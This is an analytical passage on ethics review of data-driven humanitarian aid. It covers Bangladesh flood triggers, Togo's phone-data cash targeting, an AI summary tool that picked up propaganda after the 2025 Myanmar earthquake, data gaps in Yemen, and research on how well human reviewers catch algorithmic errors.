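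At least two other triggers have full review reports: OCHA's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Burkina Faso* (2022) and the Anticipatory Action Working Group's *Drought Anticipatory Action Trigger in Niger* (2023). The Centre also examined a model from the Danish Refugee Council in 2020 but postponed the ethical review, as it explained in *Reviewing the Danish Refugee Council's Foresight Model*. In Burkina Faso, the Centre had a conflict of interest because its own analysts had built the model. Outside experts reduce that conflict, but under the draft rules the Centre chooses the experts, and the moderator comes from the same team of analysts.

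It is unclear whether the Centre for Humanitarian Data still reviews models. Its website still listed the peer review in July 2026, but the Niger report dates from January 2023.

The Bangladesh trigger probably did not go through this framework. The Centre had already released *An Updated Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics* in March 2020, but the pilot's plan mentions no peer review. According to the United Nations, the Centre's analysts developed and validated the trigger with colleagues from OCHA and the Red Cross and Red Crescent, so those who tested it against past floods were checking their own work. The Resident Coordinator and the head of OCHA, who were outside the modelling team, approved the plan, but it contained no ethical standard for them to apply to the trigger. An Oxford research ethics committee approved the later study only after WFP had decided who would get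 the cash.

### What approval in advance can miss

The most visible failure in 2020 was in the lists and payments rather than the forecast. Pandemic restrictions kept WFP from registering people in person, so it used old lists of poor households and required a working bKash account. It reached 38,000 households by phone, and about 14,600 of them (38 per cent) received no payment. Some may have moved away, but others qualified and missed out because of their account. A reviewer could have asked in June how many people on the lists used bKash and whether WFP should sign up a second payment company.

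The plan included an alternative for people who were not on the lists or did not have mobile money. Red Crescent volunteers would find them and pay them through the post office. But the volunteers needed the ten-day warning, which the plan's records suggest would often not come. Since 1987 the river had reached the activation level in five years, and the readiness trigger would have come first in only two of them, 1988 and 2019. In the other three, 2013, 2016 and 2017, the Red Crescent part of the plan could not have gone ahead under these rules. The families most likely to be missing from the lists therefore depended on the weaker forecast. Both facts were available before the flood, and an outside reviewer might have connected them.

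Other problems arise after approval. The Jamuna shifts its course and erodes the low islands where many poor families live, so the same river level at Bahadurabad could later mean different flooding downstream. Fighting could also close a road the week after reviewers approve a delivery plan.

The Bangladesh pilot used river forecasts to map flood depths, and staff combined the map with estimates of damage and poverty to rank local areas. A reviewer would have to test the final ranking as well as the predicted water level, because errors can also arise in the later steps. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (2022) describes a similar problem in a hypothetical flood response, where each model passes its own ethical assessment but errors in one model spread to the next.

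A plan could let a named official stop a payment if conditions change suddenly. The 2020 plan allowed the Resident Coordinator to call a meeting after a trigger, but only to discuss and coordinate the response, and it left no time to change the projects. A stop rule could list the permitted grounds, such as a broken gauge or fighting along the route, and require written reasons. Under this form of non-objection, the payment would go ahead unless the official stopped it within a few hours. In 2020, a week passed between the readiness trigger and the second trigger, which was enough time to check lists and roads without delaying anyone's cash. Without a readiness trigger, reviewers would have to work much faster.

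The power to stop aid can also do harm, because an official under political pressure might use it against an unpopular district. Limiting the stop to the affected area and auditing the reasons for it afterwards would reduce that risk.

Expiry dates are better suited to slow changes. The 2020 season's arrangement ended on 31 October, and the pilot was limited to two years. If no activation had occurred by 31 October, agencies would have had to return unspent money. A fixed end date gives reviewers a chance to re-examine the river, the lists and *m*. But if the next review runs late, people may face a flood with no agreed funding in place. An agency should start the renewal well before the expiry date, especially if a review can take ten months.

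### Why conflict is harder to forecast

Triggers work well for river floods because gauges give clear readings and water upstream takes days to arrive. Armed conflict gives no comparable warning. Caldwell (2022), in a research review for OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, found that past violence helps to predict further violence but that the onset of conflict is hard to predict. A model can therefore look accurate because it flags places already at war, yet miss the new conflicts where early aid would be most useful.

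Caldwell also found that researchers had not properly tested whether conflict models were calibrated. If a model is calibrated, violence should occur in about 30 per cent of the places to which it assigns a 30 per cent risk. Without that test, an agency that acts when the predicted risk reaches 50 per cent cannot know how many false alarms to expect.

People can also change their behavior in response to a conflict forecast, whereas a flood forecast does not affect the river. An armed group might attack before aid arrives, or a government might block an agency that has publicly predicted violence on its territory. Publishing the trigger, as a fair process would require, could therefore put people in danger. An agency could still use a conflict forecast for low-cost preparations, such as moving supplies closer, and leave the decision to distribute them to staff who can see what is happening.

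## Cash aid in Togo: machine learning that chose recipients

From November 2020, Togo's government used a machine-learning model to determine who received cash from Novissi, a programme for people who had lost income in the COVID-19 pandemic. Novissi means "solidarity" in the Ewé language.

Togo had no register of household incomes, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. When Novissi began in April 2020, officials therefore used the voter roll, which listed each person's home and occupation. Informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital, could register by phone, and about 510,000 people received payments. To reach the rural poor in the next phase, the government worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, and with university researchers. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe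 and evaluate the method, which they had developed themselves.

### From phone records to a payment

The government first used wealth estimates to limit the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. An existing model, trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries, had used satellite images to estimate the relative wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates, weighted by population, for each canton. The canton scores had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in a national survey, though that survey covered few households in each canton.

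To rank people within the cantons, the researchers needed examples of poor and less poor subscribers. In September 2020 Togo's statistics institute phoned people whose phone use suggested that they lived in the chosen cantons. About 35 per cent of the numbers led to a complete interview, which left 8,915 usable responses. A phone interview was too short to measure household consumption, so the researchers used a proxy means test with 12 questions, fitted to a field survey from 2018 and 2019.

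Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money from March to September 2020. The researchers turned these into roughly 1,000 measures per subscriber, such as how many contacts they had and where they made calls. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the proxy means test result from these measures. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the test. Location measures alone reached 0.35, so location accounted for much of the model's predictive power. The trained model scored every subscriber on the network.

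The budget covered 29 per cent of registrants in the eligible cantons, so the programme paid those with a predicted consumption below $1.25 a day. To claim, a person dialled a free number and entered a voter ID. Women then received about $15.50 a month and men about $13, for five months, through mobile money. After expanding to the 200 poorest cantons, the programme had paid 138,589 people by August 2021 (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*).

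### How many of the poorest the model found

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports that at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use proxy means tests, so they are the natural comparison. But Togo could not have used one without visiting households or building a register. The 2022 evaluation simulated several rules for identifying the poorest 29 per cent in two groups of phone owners: subscribers in the 100 poorest cantons, and household heads across the country. The table gives the exclusion errors, which here equal the inclusion errors.

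| Rule | Rural programme | Hypothetical national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | Used as the measure of poverty | 37% |

Later accounts have mixed figures from the two columns, which cover the rural programme and the national simulation. Nowak compares the phone model's 53 per cent error in the rural programme with 55 to 67 per cent for the government's geographic options and 37 per cent for a proxy means test. The rural range for the geographic options was 61 to 67 per cent, and the 37 per cent comes from the national simulation, where the phone model's error was 50 per cent. Nowak also calls the proxy means test the best feasible alternative,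 while noting that Togo lacked the register it required. The test would probably have done worse in practice, because the researchers fitted and evaluated it on the same survey. The phone model cut exclusion errors in the rural programme by 13 to 21 per cent, but *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, gives 4 to 21 per cent, a range that spans both columns.

The 53 per cent is also an estimate from survey respondents, not a count of rejected applicants. The rural evaluation defined the poor by the proxy means test, not by measured consumption. The test explained about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationally, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17 per cent of the variation there. The rural figure therefore measures how often two predictions disagreed, and the error against actual consumption could be higher or lower.

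### The best available rule and the people it missed

If there were places for 290 of 1,000 subscribers in the poorest cantons, the model would select about 136 of the poorest 290 and miss the other 154, at the rates in the table. Choosing the poorest prefectures first would reach 113 of them, and choosing the poorest cantons first would reach 96. The model was therefore the best option the government considered, but more than half of the people it was meant to find received nothing, while people who were less poor took their places.

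Those results justify choosing the model over the geographic rules, but they don't justify refusing aid to a particular person the programme aimed to help. That person might have received money under the prefecture rule, because changing the rule changes who is missed as well as how many. Earlier decisions, such as paying only by phone, had also limited the options. An agency that accepts a 53 per cent error in an emergency still has reason to look for the people it missed and to develop a better method before the next emergency. Whether each exclusion counts as an ethical infraction depends on the standard the agency has adopted.

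Part of the harm came from the limited budget. In the phone survey, 53 per cent of respondents had estimated consumption below an extreme poverty line of $1.43 a day. There were places for only 29 per cent, so even a perfect ranking would have left out 45 per cent of those below the line. These figures also make the inclusion error less worrying, because many people who wrongly received a place were very poor too.

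The farm-worker rule seems to have received less attention than it deserved. The researchers tested it, but the government did not consider it at the time. It would have found about 17 fewer of the 290 poorest people than the phone model, but it did slightly better than the model in the national simulation. It needed only the occupations on the voter roll, and officials could have explained it in one sentence. A reviewer in October 2020 could have asked whether finding those 17 people justified processing the phone records of millions. In an emergency the answer may well have been yes, but the reviewer would have had to weigh privacy and openness as well as accuracy.

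The researchers also compared the rules by the welfare they produced. They valued each person's situation as

*u* = −1 / (2*c*²),

where *c* is the person's daily consumption, including any aid. On this formula an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. The phone model produced the most welfare in the rural programme. Every targeting rule could also beat giving all 154,238 registrants an equal $25.93, provided planners chose the number of recipients well. This result depends partly on the eightfold ratio, a value judgement like the weight *w* in the earlier food example.

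### What the fairness audit tested

Aiken and colleagues checked the model for differences by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. Esnaashari and colleagues reviewed 75 papers, including the Togo study, and found that very few paid attention to bias.

The audit used two measures. The first compares each person's rank in the model with their rank by consumption data, which can reveal a group that the model consistently ranks as richer than it is. The second is the share of a group that the model selects minus the share that is poor. It is zero when the group gets as many places as it has poor members.

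On these measures, the model did not systematically exclude women more often than men, and the differences by ethnicity, religion, age and household type were small. No rule treated every group equally. The geographic rules had the largest gaps, probably because ethnic groups are concentrated in particular regions.

In the second measure, errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 40 of 100 people in a group are poor, and the model selects 20 of them along with 20 others who are not poor. The measure is zero, even though the model missed half of the poor people. The ranking measure can catch some of these errors, but a reviewer would also want the exclusion error for each group.

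The audit also covered the wrong population for judging the rural programme. It used household heads from the 2018–2019 survey whose phone numbers matched the phone records, because the 2020 survey had not collected all the personal details needed. This sample was national, and the people in it were older on average and less poor than the rural subscribers the programme ranked. The audit did not compare regions, although *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) reports that the accuracy of models trained on Togo's phone data differed between regions. The results appeared in March 2022, seven months after the programme ended, which was too late to change who was paid.

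### The people the model could not see

An audit of phone owners cannot detect unfairness to people without phones. In rural Togo, 71 per cent of men but only 33 per cent of women owned a phone in 2018–2019. The model could therefore treat male and female subscribers alike while the programme was still much harder for women to join. People could register a SIM card on a borrowed phone, which helped some of them, but each SIM could register only one voter.

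A person had to pass several other steps before the model's choice mattered.

| Requirement | Estimated share who met it |
|---|---|
| Hold a voter ID | 83–98% of adults |
| Have access to a phone | 50% of rural adults owned one; 85% of all households had one |
| Have used the SIM from March to September 2020 | 72–97% of registrants |
| Try to register | 35–46% of eligible people |
| Complete the registration | 72% of those who tried |
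| Fall below the model's cut-off | 47% of the poorest subscribers |

The average successful registration took four attempts, and the form required basic reading. These barriers overlap, so multiplying all six shares would overstate their combined effect. The model also identified a larger share, 61 per cent, of the poor people who had a voter ID and managed to register. If the poorest people tried to register at the average rate of about 40 per cent, and succeeded at the average rate of about 72 per cent, the programme would have selected roughly 18 per cent of them. This estimate is much lower than the 47 per cent in the evaluation, and it does not deduct people whose SIM had no recent history.

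Planners can decide how to rank people without phone data, and they have made opposite choices. In a test on an Afghan anti-poverty programme, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) ranked households without phones first, while a later study in Bangladesh ranked them last. Missing data can be a sign of poverty. In Togo's field survey, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, against $2.56 for those that did. Ranking them first would have made sense in Togo, but Novissi paid by mobile money and could not reach them. The Bangladesh flood plan, by contrast, provided for payments through the post office.

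### Who could question the programme

The oversight the researchers document was research ethics review by the University of California, Berkeley's Committee for the Protection of Human Subjects. The committee approved a randomised trial within the programme and the plan for storing the phone records and controlling access to them. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and kept the data on secure university servers. Neither paper reports that the committee reviewed the 29 per cent cut-off, the phone-only payments or the decision to use the model, which were part of the aid programme rather than the research.

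Before eligible subscribers registered, Aiken and colleagues randomly assigned them to be paid immediately or later. Of the 49,083 people who joined between November 2020 and January 2021, 27,673 were paid immediately. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, and nobody told them beforehand that the money was coming. By May, the group paid immediately had slightly better food security and mental health, by 0.06 and 0.07 standard deviations. The people who waited missed those gains for several months during a pandemic. The delay is easier to defend if the programme could not have paid everyone at once, but the trial's report does not establish this.

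Most of the people the model scored had not consented. Survey respondents agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records, but the model then scored all active subscribers, millions of people. The programme texted those classified as poor enough and invited them to register, so their records had influenced a decision about them before they applied. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) notes that a mobile-money record includes the balances of both sender and recipient, so even a person who consents exposes other people's finances.

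Asking millions of people for consent would have taken months and might have left out those who most needed help, but the government could have announced the use of phone records and let people opt out. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) used data from Togo and Nigeria to test a method that adds random noise to make individuals harder to identify. It found that large gains in privacy reduced accuracy only slightly. The method protects people against leaks, but it does not give them a say in how their data is used.

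The 2022 evaluation does not describe a way to appeal against a refusal, but it is a study of accuracy, so Togo may still have had a complaints process. Any appeal would have been difficult because the score combined hundreds of measures of phone use. A refused Novissi applicant could hardly contest the number of phone masts she had used, whereas a family refused under a proxy means test can show an official that its roof is thatch, not metal. The programme could have offered refused applicants the 12 survey questions as a second test, so that they could provide facts a person could check.

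The evaluation also leaves unclear who had formal authority to stop the programme. Togo's digital ministry and GiveDirectly ran it jointly, so either could presumably have suspended payments, but both were responsible for delivering them. An independent reviewer would have needed access to the model's errors and the authority to act on them.

### How the model aged

The researchers trained the model just before the payments began, which is the best case for precision. In a simulation with a model and phone records about 18 months old, precision fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, almost as much as the phone model's advantage over geographic targeting. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21 per cent had not been on the network in 2019, so the model could not score them from the older records.

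The trial provides weaker evidence that the model's predictions became less accurate over nine months. Among people already selected as poor, the original model explained 3 per cent of the variation in the proxy means test, while a newly trained one explained 4.9 per cent. Both figures are low, partly because the people in this group were alike.

Phone records also barely predicted hunger, a more serious problem for emergency aid. Before the payments, the same technique explained 14.3 per cent of the variation in the proxy means test across the poorest cantons but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in food security. The model ranked people by long-term poverty, although the programme began as a response to sudden loss of income. It could therefore rank someone who had just lost a job as well off if they still used their phone as before. Before checking the model's accuracy, reviewers would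 have had to ask whether the government meant to help the long-term poor or people who had suddenly lost income.

### When a household survey is worth the money

The strongest later case for phone targeting rests on cost. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared it with proxy means tests and with community meetings that rank households. For a budget *B*, a screening cost *C* and *n* recipients, each recipient gets

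(*B* − *C*) / *n*.

A more accurate method can therefore do less good if finding the right people uses up too much of the aid budget. The study measured each method's welfare gain as a share of the gain from perfect targeting at no cost, using the same welfare formula as the 2022 evaluation.

In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly had about $5 million and screened 100,000 households to find the poorest 21 per cent. The proxy means test identified 52 per cent of the target group, the phone model 32 per cent and the community meetings 26 per cent. After costs, the proxy means test achieved 58.5 per cent of the possible gain and the phone model 45.1 per cent. In Togo, the phone model did better, with 68.1 per cent against 65.7 per cent for the proxy means test.

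The phone model's narrow lead in Togo is uncertain. The data excluded households without a matching phone number, which favours the phone model, but an error in the study's costs may partly offset this. The study gives the cost of a proxy means test as $4 per household, but its total of $311,650 for 207,000 households fits a cost of $1.25. At $4, the total would be about $881,000, which would reduce each recipient's payment under the test from $78 to about $69 and increase the phone model's lead.

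The general conclusion is more reliable than the exact ranking in Togo. If a survey costs $4 per household, phone targeting does more good than a survey when the budget per household screened is below about $15 in the Bangladesh data, or $51 in the Togo data. The study estimates that phone targeting would be the best choice for up to 30 per cent of countries' social assistance programmes. Its calculation leaves out lost privacy and the difficulty of explaining a refusal, so an ethics reviewer could still reasonably prefer a survey below those thresholds.

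Other governments have adopted similar methods. The Democratic Republic of the Congo used phone-based wealth estimates to select people for cash, and Nigeria used satellite maps to choose urban areas for aid. The Bangladesh study added safeguards that were missing in Togo. Its researchers got approval from an ethics board in Dhaka as well as from Berkeley, and phone-company staff extracted the measures from the records of consenting households, so the researchers never handled the raw data.

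## The Myanmar earthquake: reviewers working from an automated summary

After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck central Myanmar on 28 March 2025, aid agencies could follow the crisis through GANNET SituationHub, an AI tool from the non-profit Data Friendly Space. SituationHub condensed reports for the people who decided where to send help. Unlike Togo's model, it did not select anyone for aid, but a false statement in a summary could still affect who received help.

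Government propaganda entered the tool's output, and a reviewer outside Data Friendly Space noticed it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Mahanta and Johnson, July 2026) gives the organisation's account of the incident.

### How the tool informed allocation

SituationHub searches a store of documents for relevant passages, and a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) summarizes them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Mahanta and Johnson write that people choose the tool's sources, so it does not search the whole web, and that it took in material automatically after the earthquake. Presumably staff approved the outlets and the software collected whatever those outlets published, in which case nobody had checked each article. An undated product page, Data Friendly Space's *GANNET SituationHub*, lists government reports among the "verified sources" and says that expert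 review keeps all output "bias-free".

Agencies used the results. Data Friendly Space launched an emergency version of its tool within a couple of days, at the request of OCHA's partners in Myanmar, and sent daily updates to the group that analysed needs for the response. The country director of Welthungerhilfe, a German aid organisation, said in a testimonial in Data Friendly Space's *Human Intelligence Powered by AI* that the tool was very useful in building the organisation's earthquake response.

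Analysts wrote Data Friendly Space's *Myanmar Earthquake Situation Report* (2025) with GANNET's help a week after the earthquake. The report named six priority areas and several priority groups, such as people with disabilities and households headed by women, but recommended no quantities of aid. The six areas were the six regions that the earthquake had affected, home to about 28 million people, so agencies still had to choose among them.

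The report also shows how uncertainty can disappear within a single document. Its opening pages compare the military government's count of 3,145 deaths with an estimate of 3,838 from local media and aid assessments. A later section states 3,838 as fact. A committee member who read only that section would not know that anyone disputed the number.

### How the propaganda was found

The propaganda had the wording and layout of ordinary crisis reports, and the software could not tell them apart. The Myanmar Information Management Unit flagged the material during a manual review. Data Friendly Space's staff then overrode the software and excluded the material from their analysis. Mahanta and Johnson write that it had already entered the tool's analytical output by then.

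Mahanta and Johnson leave out much of what an auditor would ask. They do not give the number of propaganda items, their content, the dates or how long they stayed in the output. They also do not say who read them or whether Data Friendly Space sent those readers a correction. They imply that staff removed the propaganda before it shaped any decision, but they offer no evidence for this, and they are presenting the account of the organisation that built the tool.

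The unit that noticed the problem produced its own basic maps of the damage within three hours, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. The maps drew on population data, maps of past earthquakes and the first reports from the field. Nobody has explained exactly how the unit's staff recognised the propaganda, but this data and their knowledge of Myanmar probably helped.

Conditions in Myanmar made such mistakes more likely. The Eco-Business article *In Myanmar, internet shutdowns hinder earthquake aid response* quotes a resident who did not learn for more than 24 hours that the earthquake had struck beyond his own area. Help took three days to reach his town. When people in the worst-hit places cannot get online, official statements make up a larger share of the information a program can collect.

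Mahanta and Johnson describe two other errors. In one, the tool cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon, because it had stored and labelled its sources incorrectly. In the other, the tool repeatedly combined its reporting on Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Data Friendly Space had to reconfigure the tool to report on each governorate, or province, separately.

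Merging areas can distort an allocation. Suppose 90 per cent of the 2 million people in one area are hungry, and 20 per cent of the 3 million in another. A merged summary would show that 48 per cent of 5 million people are hungry. If a committee then divides food by population, the first area gets 40 per cent of the food, although 75 per cent of the hungry people live there. The 48 per cent figure is accurate, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

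### Authority and competence

Mahanta and Johnson distinguish the authority to overrule a system from the competence to know when to do so. An organisation can grant authority by changing its rules, but competence requires understanding what the system can and cannot do. Without that understanding, reviewers risk becoming "passive validators" of its output.

A committee that sees only the system's own summary cannot tell when the system has relied on a false report, however able its members are. Suppose a report falsely claims that a town has enough food, and the system repeats the claim. The summary reads exactly as it would if the claim were true, so members are equally likely to object in either case. If they reject 10 per cent of sound summaries of this kind, they will also reject 10 per cent of the false ones, which is no better than choosing at random. Reading more carefully does not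 help, and neither does adding members who know nothing else about the town.

This limit applies only to errors that leave the text plausible. A careful reader will notice when a summary contradicts itself. In the April report, for instance, one section gives the number of children separated from their families as 184 and another as around 120. The second figure is older and covers only two regions, so both may be right, but a reader needs the sources to check.

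The distinction also affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Mahanta and Johnson argue that if people make the final decision, responsibility for harm rests with human judgement. That is hard to accept when the reviewers could not have seen the error. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite a warning that people in this position can become scapegoats for the failures of a system they could not inspect. It seems fairer to hold reviewers responsible for ignoring evidence they had, and managers responsible for deciding what evidence reviewers received.

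### Missing and manipulated data in Yemen

In Yemen, the main problem for reviewers was that nobody had been able to collect some of the data. Paulus, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing data bias in crisis information management*, interviewed 25 managers and analysts from aid organisations and donors in early 2021 and examined 47 reports and datasets. They found that agencies had too little data from the Houthi-controlled north and from active conflict zones. Hunger maps were blank for the most densely populated parts of the country. One Yemeni manager said the year's hunger assessments had covered only the southern governorates, where about 30 per cent of the population lives.

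Agencies had few other sources of information. *The challenges of humanitarian information and analysis*, a Humanitarian Practice Network article on Yemen, notes that famine analysis there relied almost entirely on the five-phase hunger scale and the assessments behind it.

The authorities also made organisations remove survey questions about sexual violence, domestic abuse and the recruitment of children, and tried to place their own people in survey teams. Women were under-represented, and in one assessment 87 per cent of the people sampled were men.

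Analysts often knew about these problems but mostly did not correct them. According to Paulus and colleagues, organisations lacked the access, money and political will to do so. One interviewee said that colleagues had recalculated a set of figures 17 times because donors or managers did not like the results. Others said that organisations left known errors in place because a correction would expose their own shortcomings.

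Funding can also prolong the gaps. Donors prefer to fund work on problems with strong evidence, so a poorly documented problem attracts little money, including money to document it. Paulus and colleagues expect machine learning to reinforce such biases, although they did not test this. An AI summary could do the same if it treats a lack of reports from an area as a lack of need.

The study explains how the gaps arose but does not measure how much aid went to the wrong places. An agency cannot correct for the gaps just by raising its estimates for the north. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, argues that aid organisations used flawed data to support exaggerated claims about famine, which helped them raise money. Agencies may have overstated the crisis as a whole while missing severe need in particular districts.

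Reviewers who discover manipulated data must also decide how to respond. In June 2019 WFP accused one of the warring parties in Yemen of adding its own supporters to food aid lists. It then halted deliveries in parts of the country, which affected hundreds of thousands of hungry people. WFP had good reason to stop aid from reaching a warring party, but most of the people who lost food had probably not manipulated any data. A review body should therefore agree in advance on less harmful responses, such as registering people again while deliveries continue.

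### Experiments on human reviewers

Earlier research found that people sometimes miss an algorithm's errors and sometimes catch them. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) gave participants recruited online statistical risk scores and asked them to predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court if released before trial, and whether borrowers would repay their loans. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate the scores or their own predictions were, and they did not rely more on the scores when the scores were more accurate.

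De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in the United States. Staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to display the wrong score for some cases. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

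The hotline staff were trained, handled real cases and had information from the caller, while the online participants had only a short profile of each person. The two studies cannot show which of these differences explains why the hotline staff did better. But the results are consistent with the argument about summaries, since the hotline staff had information that did not come from the algorithm.

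For *On the interplay of data and cognitive bias in crisis information management* (2022), Paulus, Fathi and colleagues tested 24 people in The Hague in January 2020. Of these, 21 had experience as crisis analysts or decision-makers. The participants formed three groups, each responsible for a fictional country with an epidemic. The analysts in each group had two and a half hours to study the data and prepare maps, tables or charts. They then briefed the decision-makers, who had to place a limited number of ten-bed treatment centres.

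The researchers had hidden the worst-affected district by splitting its records among the analysts. In one country, this district had 310 cases over four months, more than any other, but each analyst's file covered only one month. The analyst with the first month saw 5 cases, which made the district look like the least affected in the country. The analysts could find the total only by combining their files.

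The analysts failed to correct the data even when they noticed something was wrong. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a preference for quick results. The decision-makers then relied on the flawed maps and tables, and a follow-up survey found that participants favoured information that supported what they had already decided.

The experiment was small, and every group received biased data, so it cannot show how well the same people would have done with complete files. It also tested the effect of flawed data, not of advice from an algorithm. Even so, the decision-makers were in much the same position as an ethics committee that receives a finished summary, and having experienced people at both stages did not solve the problem.

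Work from 2025 and 2026 adds arguments and field experience. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green's 2022 conclusion that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and cite his proposal to rely more on institutional oversight. They themselves propose matching the degree of human control to the risk, but they did not test this on reviewers. Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, warn that a recommendation can gain undue authority when it appears on a dashboard or fits what a funder expects. They also point out that AI can alter meaning much earlier, when it translates or sorts survey answers. They co-founded KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that is adding such features, so they know the risk first-hand but also have an interest in how agencies respond.

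These recent works do not measure how often aid staff notice a wrong recommendation. An agency could find out by planting false reports in practice summaries and counting how many its reviewers catch. It would also need this figure to decide whether review is worth the delay.

### What reviewers need

Different errors call for different checks.

| Error | Example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
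| The summary misreports its source | Information about Cameroon attributed to another appeal | Open the cited document |
| The source is false | Propaganda in Myanmar | Ask someone with independent knowledge of the area |
| The summary merges unlike places | Gaza and the West Bank | Request figures for each area |
| Data are missing | Northern Yemen | Compare a map of the data with a map of the population |

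Reviewers can do the first check with links to sources, which Data Friendly Space included in its April report. The links do not help with propaganda, because the cited article does contain the claim. To catch propaganda, reviewers need a source that the system did not supply. They also have to check where each source got its information, since five articles that repeat one government statement count as one source.

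On a map of Sierra Leone during the West African Ebola epidemic, the areas that reported cases matched the areas with mobile-phone coverage. Paulus and colleagues take this as a clear sign that cases elsewhere went unreported. But phone masts and infections may both be concentrated where more people live, so the match is better treated as a reason to send someone to check the areas without coverage.

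Local knowledge is often the quickest way to test a suspicious claim. CDAC Network's *Snapshot* (2025), on Myanmar after the earthquake, calls for funding local networks of journalists, young people and volunteers who verify information. An agency would have to set up these networks before a disaster and protect their members, who could be in danger if a government learned they had contradicted it. The agency should also consult people from more than one community.

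Summaries should state the uncertainty next to each important figure. For the Myanmar death toll, that would mean stating who counted the deaths, on what date, and which areas they could not reach. Reviewers also need to know about deliberate omissions. In the occupied Palestinian territories, Data Friendly Space has a policy of not naming certain organisations, to protect staff and keep access for aid. This may be justified, but a committee that does not know about the policy could misread the summary.

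Even with good sources, reviewers rarely have time to check every statement. If 3 of the 60 statements in a summary misreport their sources, a reviewer who checks 10 at random has a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and one who checks 30 at random has an 88 per cent chance. Reviewers would usually do better to start with the few statements that the allocation depends on.

Mahanta and Johnson recommend a similar approach, with light review for background information and closer review for anything that directly affects resources. But a background paragraph on road conditions may later determine which district gets food. Extra time may also achieve little if everyone uses it to produce results faster, as the analysts in The Hague seem to have done. An agency could assign one reviewer solely to look for missing or conflicting data.

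Finally, reviewers must be able to override a recommendation without being penalised for the resulting delay or embarrassment. Mahanta and Johnson argue that organisations that discourage disagreement with an algorithm will get less accurate oversight, and the uncorrected errors in Yemen support this. Overrides can also be mistaken or biased, so an agency should require a short written reason for each one and later check a sample of both rejected and accepted recommendations. If it checked only the rejections, reviewers would learn that agreeing with the algorithm was safest.

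## AllotNet: a proposed system that ranks households for human review

AllotNet is proposed software that would rank households for aid and leave the decisions to people. Nowak, its only author, describes it in a November 2026 preprint. He has not yet trained any part of it on real data. He funded the work himself and declares that he intends to train an allocation model on the results of his study.

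AllotNet's central rule is that the system may queue households for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. The rule is based on three government scandals, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which automated systems wrongly denied people benefits or demanded money from them.

### Learning moral weights from the public

AllotNet's moral judgements would come from an online study called Allot, modelled on the Moral Machine experiment, which gathered 40 million decisions about how self-driving cars should behave in a crash. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in about forty minutes, in one of six languages. The budget never covers everyone, and depending on the dilemma, participants can choose a recipient, split the money, refuse everyone, or skip the question and give a reason. Only 12 people had taken the study by late August 2026, all before its launch, and Nowak excludes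 their answers.

The study scores each option on seven criteria drawn from theories of fair distribution, and the model estimates how much weight people give each one. Suppose there were only two criteria, urgency and reach. One option scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.2 on reach, and another scores 0.3 and 0.8. Someone who gives urgency a weight of 3 and reach a weight of 1 values the options at 2.9 and 1.7, so chooses the first. Someone with the opposite weights values them at 1.5 and 2.7, so chooses the second. Averaging the two people's weights gives 2 for each criterion, and both options then score 2.2, which implies indifference even though each person had a clear preference.

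AllotNet therefore learns eight patterns of weights instead of one. For each participant, it estimates a blend of these patterns from details such as language, country and speed of answering. The value of an option to that participant is, apart from a small correction,

*u* = *g*₁(*B*₁ · *x*) + … + *g*₈(*B*₈ · *x*),

where *x* is the option's list of scores, *B*₁ to *B*₈ are the eight sets of weights, and *g*₁ to *g*₈ are the shares of each pattern in the blend. The higher *u* is, the more likely the participant is to choose that option.

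This keeps disagreement visible, but the part of AllotNet that spends the budget applies a single set of weights to every household. Someone still has to decide how much each pattern counts, and taking the weights from the average participant would bring back the averaging problem.

The participants may also be the wrong people to ask, because the study does not recruit vulnerable populations and so will probably include few people who depend on aid. Their answers may depend on how the study words its questions. Verma, Morais and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that cognitive biases can hinder fair allocation of aid, and they test whether showing people text or charts, and groups or individuals, makes a difference. Allot presents some dilemmas in more than one form with the same numbers, so researchers can measure this effect. But if people answer the two forms differently, researchers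 cannot tell from the data which answer is their moral judgement.

Even a stable majority view would not settle what an agency should do, because it might conflict with impartiality.

### Switching off favouritism

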